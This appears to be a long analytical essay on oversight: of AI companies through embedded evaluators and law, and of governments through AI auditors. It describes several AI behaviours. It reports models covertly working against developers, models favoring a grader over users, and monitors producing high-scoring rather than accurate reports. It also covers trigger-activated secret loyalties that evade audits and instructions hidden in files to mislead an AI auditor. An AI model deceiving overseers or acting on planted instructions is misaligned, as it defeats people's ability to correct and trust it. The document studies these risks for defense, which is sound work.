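Because of redactions, readers had to take much of METR's November 5 report about Anthropic on trust. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader right than the one it had described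 in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work.

The access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that no test of a model could have found. In a public report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as large but short of a doubling. A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible,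 but it sounded more reassuring than the private one. Comparing the two is a modest way to oversee the people who run the company.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

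METR can fix some of this. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, which should let it hire more people. But money cannot give METR a legal right to keep its access. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners after a critical report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access if it were willing to accept the bad publicity.

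### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, after Anthropic's pledge, Altman promised that OpenAI would also offer evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the four groups it chose:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
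- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem to be free to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. After the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR, some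 employees may prefer not to contact Apollo.

Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication or redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce's terms are similar in some ways. Its six-week pilot is unpaid, and OpenAI must approve each member of the team. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. The team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question executives, so if it is willing to act, it may be a more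 useful reader than the public.

Apollo and OpenAI were already at odds over their safety pilot in early December. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted their whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had earlier told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

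Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Without that right, OpenAI could have presented a narrow review as a thorough one.

### What the law requires

Both companies let evaluators in voluntarily, but state laws now impose some duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation will be $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

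A duty to report works only if the company notices an incident and recognizes it as reportable. Independent audits depend less on the company's vigilance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

California's whistleblower law also protects employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It does not give the same protection to those who go to a nonprofit evaluator or a newspaper.

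The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. But some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the EU's powers would be weakest during development, when Apollo thinks outside scrutiny matters most.

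In the United States, the White House also has a voluntary accord with the industry. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards. OpenAI says its four assessments meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers this claim plausible. A company may therefore be able to satisfy the accord with a review whose scope it sets itself.

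These rules mostly concern models and incidents. They would reveal little about what executives ask a company's AI to do.

### When a company's own AI does the monitoring

An AI company produces more records than people can read, so it needs AI to monitor them, and the obvious choice is its own. Suppose the company uses a model to review the work of other copies of that model and to read the messages of the engineers building its successor. If the model has learned to overlook some kind of misconduct, it will miss it in both, and it may also help train the same blind spot into the successor. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem when it describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

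Such a flaw can arise without anyone planting it. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favor what their grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders say they want. A monitor with that tendency might learn to write reports that score well rather than accurate ones. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI was using to monitor its internal AI agents.

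Outside evaluators can run into the same problem. Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI for the November assessment, and METR used it mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's models helped examine Anthropic. This is less worrying for simple calculations, which a person can repeat, than for summaries of thousands of messages.

The problem is worst when the monitor is meant to watch executives, because they can have its instructions changed. An outside auditor can test for favoritism by planting records of violations, for example 50 under engineers' names and 50 identical ones under executives' names. If the monitor reports 45 of the engineers' violations but only 10 of the executives', it is treating executives more leniently, whether someone instructed it to or it learned to on its own. The auditor can interpret this result without help from the company's AI. But the test works only if the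 monitor cannot recognize the planted records and the company doesn't know when to expect them.

### What an audit for secret loyalties would have to show

Commercial AI has already come close to the secret loyalties that Forethought describes, in which a model covertly favors someone other than its users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model perform worse for people using it to develop advanced AI. Anthropic had announced the policy, so this was not a secret loyalty, but users could not have told from the model's answers that its performance was reduced. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company then changed the policy.

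An auditor would first have to confirm that the model being examined is the one the institution uses, since a company could hand over a clean copy. The auditor could confirm this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two files. The auditor would also need records of the data and instructions used in training, and of who approved them.

The auditor could then test the model's behavior with pairs of cases that differ only in the names, such as an invoice from the developer's business partner and the same invoice from a stranger. Consistent differences in the model's responses would suggest favoritism. But a careful designer would make the loyalty appear only after a trigger, perhaps an unusual phrase. If the trigger appears in one of every million documents, an auditor who tests 100,000 ordinary documents has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. An overseer that processes 10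 million documents a year would encounter it about ten times, and whoever planted the loyalty could use the phrase whenever they liked.

Auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden goal if they can study its internals and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The experiment shows that such an audit can work, but a real conspirator would probably hide the goal more carefully and might falsify the training records. The experiment also suggests that an assessor who sees only part of one model's training could not rule out a loyalty that someone had introduced elsewhere.

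The auditor would also have to examine earlier models, because a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. Alternatively, people and unrelated AI systems could check what the earlier models contributed to the new model's code and training data.

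## Partial exemptions and independent overseers

Audits can make it less likely that an AI overseer secretly favors someone, but they cannot rule it out. A government can also limit the harm a captured overseer could do by restricting which records the overseer reads, when it reads them and what it may report. These partial exemptions lower the risk that power becomes concentrated around the overseer. Most also give corrupt officials some room to avoid detection, though how much varies a lot.

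### Money without deliberation

Under the simplest design, AI monitors an institution's money but not its drafts, notes and private messages. The AI can still detect most theft, but it lacks much of the information it would need to predict dissent.

Payments aren't always easy to separate from deliberations. If Judge Marin's court pays a toxicologist for advice during a trial against a drug company, the invoice suggests that she doubts one side's expert. A legislator's train tickets may show whom she has been meeting. Officials can also abuse the distinction by claiming that a suspicious payment was part of their deliberations. A court could withhold records of payments connected with an open case until the case ends, then show them to the auditors in full, so that nobody could hide a payment permanently.

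This design misses most bribes, because an outsider pays them and the money never passes through the institution's accounts.

### Oversight by the institution's own branch

A branch of government can also run the AI that oversees it. If only a judicial inspectorate can use the software, a president cannot use it to pressure judges, although a senior judge still could. The main weakness is leniency. Chinese judges who reviewed their colleagues' rulings often excused them, and the US House of Representatives gave its own ethics office no subpoena power.

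An outside body can test for leniency without reading every file. Suppose an inspectorate closes 200 complaints in a year, including ten serious ones that it has buried. If outside reviewers pick 20 of the 200 at random and read those files in full, they have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the ten. The inspectorate can't prepare because it doesn't know which files they will pick. But the check can't catch complaints for which the inspectorate never opened a file.

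### Random audits and delayed release

An overseer that monitors everyone continuously can look for something to use against anyone who becomes inconvenient. A public lottery, like the one Brazil used to select municipalities for audit, prevents the overseer from choosing its targets. If a lottery picks 10 percent of a country's judges each year, a judge has a 41 percent chance of at least one audit within five years. This makes regular bribe-taking risky while leaving 90 percent of judges unexamined in any year.

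Random audits are bad at finding fraud that shows up only when someone compares two records, such as the two benefit claims by the village official in Ningbo. If auditors had sampled each record with a 10 percent chance, they would have drawn both only 1 percent of the time. They could solve this by drawing people instead of records and checking all of each person's records. The draw also needs protection, because an overseer that can repeat it in private can keep going until an opponent's name comes up.

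Delaying access to records protects a decision while someone could still influence it. An auditor might receive a court's case files six months after the judgment, and the public years later. If the delay is too long, corrupt officials may escape punishment. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges for a US federal crime, so an auditor who waited five years to see the files would often discover a bribe too late for charges.

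A delay also gives the institution time to alter its records. To guard against this, a court can publish a digital fingerprint of each file on the day it closes the case. The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the file, and changing even a comma produces a different code. When the court releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the two codes. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the case closed, but not that the file was accurate to begin with.

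### Statistics without names

Publishing only averages lets outsiders study a court without giving them a score for each judge, but people can sometimes work out one judge's figure by comparing two averages. Suppose a report on a court's five judges gives an average robbery sentence of 40 months. A second report on the same year leaves out Marin, one of the five, who has since moved to another court, and gives an average of 37.5 months. If each judge sentenced the same number of robbers, anyone can calculate that Marin's average was 50 months.

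The publisher can make this harder by adding a small random number to each figure. If each published average may be off by up to two months in either direction, the court's figure is still useful. But the errors multiply when someone tries to isolate Marin's figure, so that estimate could be off by as much as 18 months. The protection weakens if the publisher releases many versions of the same figure, because the random errors tend to cancel out.

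Similar methods let separate bodies study their records together without exchanging them. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has helped the national statistics agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy with joint analyses of this kind, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). A justice ministry and a tax office could do the same to learn whether judges' wealth tends to grow faster in some regions than others.

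If a region's figures look strange, however, someone still needs a lawful way to find out who is responsible.

### Access by warrant

A warrant rule keeps records closed until investigators show a judge specific evidence of a crime. It greatly reduces the overseer's leverage, since nobody can browse the files for a useful secret. But the best evidence of a crime may be in the closed files, so a careful official who leaves no trace elsewhere is fairly safe from being caught.

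The rule also depends on judges willing to refuse requests. From 1979 to 2012, the secret US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 requests. The government may have brought only strong requests, and the court made it change some of them, but the court normally heard only the government's side. A lawyer who argues for the absent official would help.

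Even a justified search can expose unrelated material. Investigators who want a judge's messages about one payment may have to copy her whole mailbox and read much of it to find them. An AI system could do that reading and hand over only the relevant messages.

### An auditor that reports almost nothing

In a talk on surveillance, Garfinkel (2018) compared this idea to a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer without a dog has to either open a bag and see everything in it or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate dog, the officer learns only whether the bag contains a bomb. The bag's owner can also hear whether the dog barked, which makes it hard for the officer to lie about the reason for a search.

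Garfinkel also described a way to search records without collecting them. If someone robs three banks, the police may want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the phone records of tens of thousands of people and look for matches. With secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, the holders of the records can jointly calculate the list of matches without revealing anything else. The police might receive one or two names. Garfinkel believed that Estonia's government had used a similar method to find tax fraud by comparing companies' private accounts. A court could use the technique to compare its judges' shareholdings with the companies in its cases, and learn only where the two lists overlap.

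These methods work well for matching lists but cannot tell whether an email offers a bribe, which a language model can at least try to judge. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposed that a model with no memory and with fixed limits on what leaves the system could act as a go-between that all sides trust.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype of such an auditor. The design calls for the AI to run inside sealed hardware, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An audit works as follows:

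1. The institution takes a digital fingerprint of every file, so it cannot swap a file once the audit has begun.
2. The overseer sends a question that has a yes or no answer.
3. The AI auditor searches the files and replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A filter blocks anything else.
4. The institution receives the auditor's reasoning in encrypted form, which the overseer cannot read without the institution's help.
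5. When the session ends, the auditor keeps no memory of what it read.

Rowstron tested the prototype auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers. When he paired each codebase with the right paper and asked whether the code implemented it, the answer was yes for 18, and he judged the other three answers to be justified. When he substituted a wrong paper, the answer was no for all 21. The auditor was less reliable on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was good enough for everyday use. Those answers should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. Answers to a question like "Has this judge behaved improperly?" would probably be even less reliable.

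The test also fell short of the full design. Rowstron simulated the sealed hardware and sent material to one of Google's models, which would be a serious compromise for a court. He expects companies will soon run their best models inside sealed hardware too.

### How a sealed auditor can fail

Even one-word answers can reveal a secret if the overseer asks enough questions. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so Rowstron's suggested limit of about 40 questions caps the leak at about 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a codebase, but it could identify four officials out of 100,000, since picking out each one takes about 17 bits. A president might need only one answer to learn whether a draft judgment goes against the government.

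The choice of questions therefore matters more than the limit on their number. Rowstron suggests letting the institution approve each question in advance, but a corrupt institution would refuse the useful ones. A legislature could instead debate and publish a short list of permitted questions, such as whether a judge's messages discuss payment from a party to a case. An answer of "true" would let investigators ask for a warrant but not accuse anyone, because most alarms may be false when corruption is rare.

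An AI auditor in sealed hardware can unintentionally reveal secrets when it writes longer answers. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that sealed hardware does not stop a model from leaking private material through its answers. Training the model to resist repeating such material and adding a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers reduced the leaks to a negligible level in their tests.

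Deletion is also hard to confirm from outside. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial AI assistants after deleting the chat history but leaving their stored memory in place, and some still disclosed personal facts. Microsoft's Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it under a more hostile test. *Beyond Private Training* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a system leaves a deleted record out of its results but still reads it internally for almost every search. An inspector who checked only the results would think the record was gone. Giving the auditor no long-term memory is therefore safer than relying on deletion.

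The sealed hardware also has weaknesses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one version of the technology, notes that it can prove which code someone loaded but not that the code is correct. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that in 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks that extract secrets from sealed hardware using a device placed between the computer and its memory. Installing the device requires physical access to the machine, so neither the institution nor the overseer should have sole control of the building where it sits.

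A corrupt institution could also hide instructions to the AI in its own files, such as a note to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the design cannot fully prevent this. The design does preserve signed evidence of what the AI read, so a later investigator could prove the instructions were there.

An ideal audit would prove to the overseer that an institution had followed the rules and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers call such a proof a zero-knowledge proof. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that this is not always possible when the check depends on an outside source, such as a person's judgment or a laboratory test. It becomes possible if the source digitally signs each answer. For example, an ethics lawyer could examine a judge's gifts and sign a finding on each one, and the overseer could check the signatures without learning what the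 gifts were. But the lawyer would still see the gifts, so both the judge and the overseer would have to trust the lawyer.

### A fourth branch

Somebody still has to run the lottery, choose the questions and receive the answers. The three traditional branches often have a conflict of interest. A ruling party that might lose an honest election should not count the votes, and a minister who takes bribes should not supervise the bribery investigators. Tushnet (2020), in *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, argues that such conflicts justify a separate "fourth branch" of permanent bodies that protect the constitution. These bodies can include electoral commissions, anticorruption agencies and state auditors, and South Africa's constitution gives them their own chapter.

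Some constitutional scholars call these independent overseers guarantor institutions, because each guarantees a particular rule that powerful people have the motive and means to break. A constitution can protect such a body from the ruling party by making it hard to abolish and by giving opposition parties a say in appointments. These protections aim to prevent control by one party rather than to remove politics entirely, which is impossible in work like policing elections.

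A fully independent guarantor institution would be dangerous, because nobody could correct it if it abused its power. *Institutions Protecting Democracy* (Tushnet, 2018) draws on an anticorruption inquiry in South Africa to argue that these bodies need some accountability to other political actors as well as independence. Tushnet's later book examines anticorruption efforts, electoral bodies and audit offices in several countries, and finds that they do not always protect democracy and sometimes undermine it.

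### Three anticorruption agencies

Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) achieved a great deal against corruption, but its purpose later changed. The colonial government set it up in 1974, after Peter Godber, a senior police officer under investigation for corruption, fled to Britain. It stood outside the police force and reported directly to the governor. It broke up bribery rings in the police, and Hong Kong later became one of the least corrupt places in Asia. But the agency was never independent of the head of the government. In 2021, it began arresting people for urging others to cast blank ballots, which Hong Kong had made a crime.

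In Romania, the National Anticorruption Directorate (DNA) prosecuted ministers, legislators and mayors. The president dismissed its chief prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi, in 2018 after the Constitutional Court required him to carry out the justice minister's request. The European Court of Human Rights ruled, after she had left, that Romania had violated her rights. The DNA's critics also made the serious complaint that its prosecutors relied on Romania's domestic intelligence service for wiretaps, a practice the Constitutional Court ended in 2016. An anticorruption agency that depends on an intelligence service for equipment, or for AI, is not fully independent.

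Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) could tap phones without a judge's permission, and its cases led to prison sentences for a speaker of parliament and a chief justice of the Constitutional Court. In September 2019, parliament passed a law that made its staff civil servants and required it to get permission from a new supervisory board before tapping a phone. Large student protests did not stop the law. In 2021, the Constitutional Court removed the permission rule, but 57 employees lost their jobs that year after a civics test that critics saw as a way to get rid of independent investigators.

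There was a reasonable case for some outside control over the KPK's wiretaps, but the agency had repeatedly investigated the legislature that passed the new law. Legislators could change the agency so easily because an ordinary law had created it. A constitutional guarantee would have made that harder, though not impossible.

All three agencies kept their names and offices after their leadership or purpose changed. If the KPK had built an AI archive of every official's messages, the people who took over in 2019 would have inherited it. An agency that deletes what it reads leaves much less for its next leaders to misuse.

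### Moving inspectors general to Congress

US inspectors general work inside the agencies they inspect, and President Trump has removed many of them. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* suggests that Congress take them over. Congress did something similar in 1921, when it took auditing away from the Treasury and gave it to what is now the Government Accountability Office. The office's head serves a single fifteen-year term, and Congress, not the president, can remove them. The office survived several early attempts to weaken it, including President Hoover's 1932 executive order to dismantle it.

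Inspectors general can now open many of an agency's files, including those on its cloud systems, without asking anyone to send them. Many can also carry out searches and make arrests. They would probably lose those powers if they were moved, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove.

Losing direct access would be a particular problem for AI oversight, because software can check every transaction only if it can reach them all, and an agency that sends records on request can leave some out. But working inside an agency does not guarantee access either. In 2025 the Education Department's acting inspector general told Congress that officials had unreasonably denied or delayed her requests for documents and staff. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. When an agency refuses access, Congress can use its control of the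 budget to respond. It once used the funding of the Commerce Department's top lawyer to make the department hand over records.

*The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) proposes strengthening the existing offices instead, with measures including fixed terms, protected budgets and a rule against dismissal without good cause. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on agency heads makes the dismissal rule doubtful at the federal level, though it does not stop states and cities from protecting their own inspectors. The decision also makes moving the federal inspectors more attractive. Still, a Congress controlled by the president's party might not press him hard, wherever the inspectors work.

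Congress could also leave the inspectors where they are and give its own auditors a separate connection to the same records. Each would then notice if the other ignored something obvious, but someone would have to decide what happens when they disagree.

### Three overseers

Suppose a country has three AI overseers, each with a 10 percent chance of having been captured. A captured overseer hides real offenses and invents false ones whenever its captor wants. If the captures are independent, the risks depend on how many overseers must agree before an alarm counts.

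| Rule | Chance that captors can suppress a true alarm | Chance that captors can make a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer can raise an alarm | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of these rules, but all three use one compromised model | 10% | 10% |

If any one of the three overseers can raise an alarm, suppressing it requires control of all three, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. A false accusation requires control of only one, and the chance that at least one is controlled is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.271.

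If two of the three overseers must agree, captors need to control at least two for either purpose. The chance that they control exactly two is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.027. Adding the 0.001 chance that they control all three gives 0.028.

The last row assumes a 10 percent chance that someone has compromised a model that all three overseers use. Whoever compromised it would control all three votes, so the number of votes required to raise an alarm would make no difference.

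With five independent overseers, three of whom must agree, both risks fall to 0.9 percent. But if all five use a model that has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, neither risk can fall below 5 percent, even if the country adds a hundred more overseers that use it.

Overseers can also fail together without sharing a model. If all three read the same ministry database, an official who falsifies an entry fools them all. If one president appoints all three directors, he can choose three loyal people. It might be better for the courts, the opposition and the full legislature to choose one overseer each, and for each overseer to have its own supplier and its own access to the original records. The 10 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows how independent three real overseers would be, so the table is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting failures.

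A country can use different rules for different purposes. It could let any one overseer start a confidential inquiry but require two to publish an accusation or punish someone. A captured overseer could then start a pointless inquiry but could not punish anyone by itself. Even a confidential inquiry can frighten an official, so she should have the right to be told about it within a fixed time.

### Who oversees the overseer

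The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) suggested in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that the chain could close into a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third.

Government bodies could form a similar circle. An anticorruption agency could monitor the finances of ministries and courts, a legislative audit office could inspect the agency, and courts could hear complaints against the audit office. Hurwicz's circle works only if being watched makes each guard honest. It would fail if the guards agreed to share the treasure, or if they were all AI systems with the same flaw.

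Hurwicz also thought that some people would enforce the rules because they believed in them, even when doing so harmed them. He called these people "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. Kwak Jong-keun came close to being one when he did not carry out the order to drag lawmakers out of South Korea's parliament, although he had sent troops there.

People sometimes expose corruption out of ambition rather than conscience. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation, and those responsible for the bribery went to trial. He thought the officials probably acted out of self-interest, because the case helped their careers and protected them from blame. An overseer is safer to trust if an ambitious outsider, such as an opposition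 politician or a rival agency, stands to gain by exposing its misconduct.

Hurwicz placed voters at the top in a democracy because they can remove officials who fail to control the guards below them. Brazilian voters punished mayors after bad audits. But voters cannot read the overseer's secret files, and they may not notice when it stops examining the president's friends. An overseer could make this easier to notice by publishing how many cases it opened and closed in each institution, and every instruction it received to drop a case.
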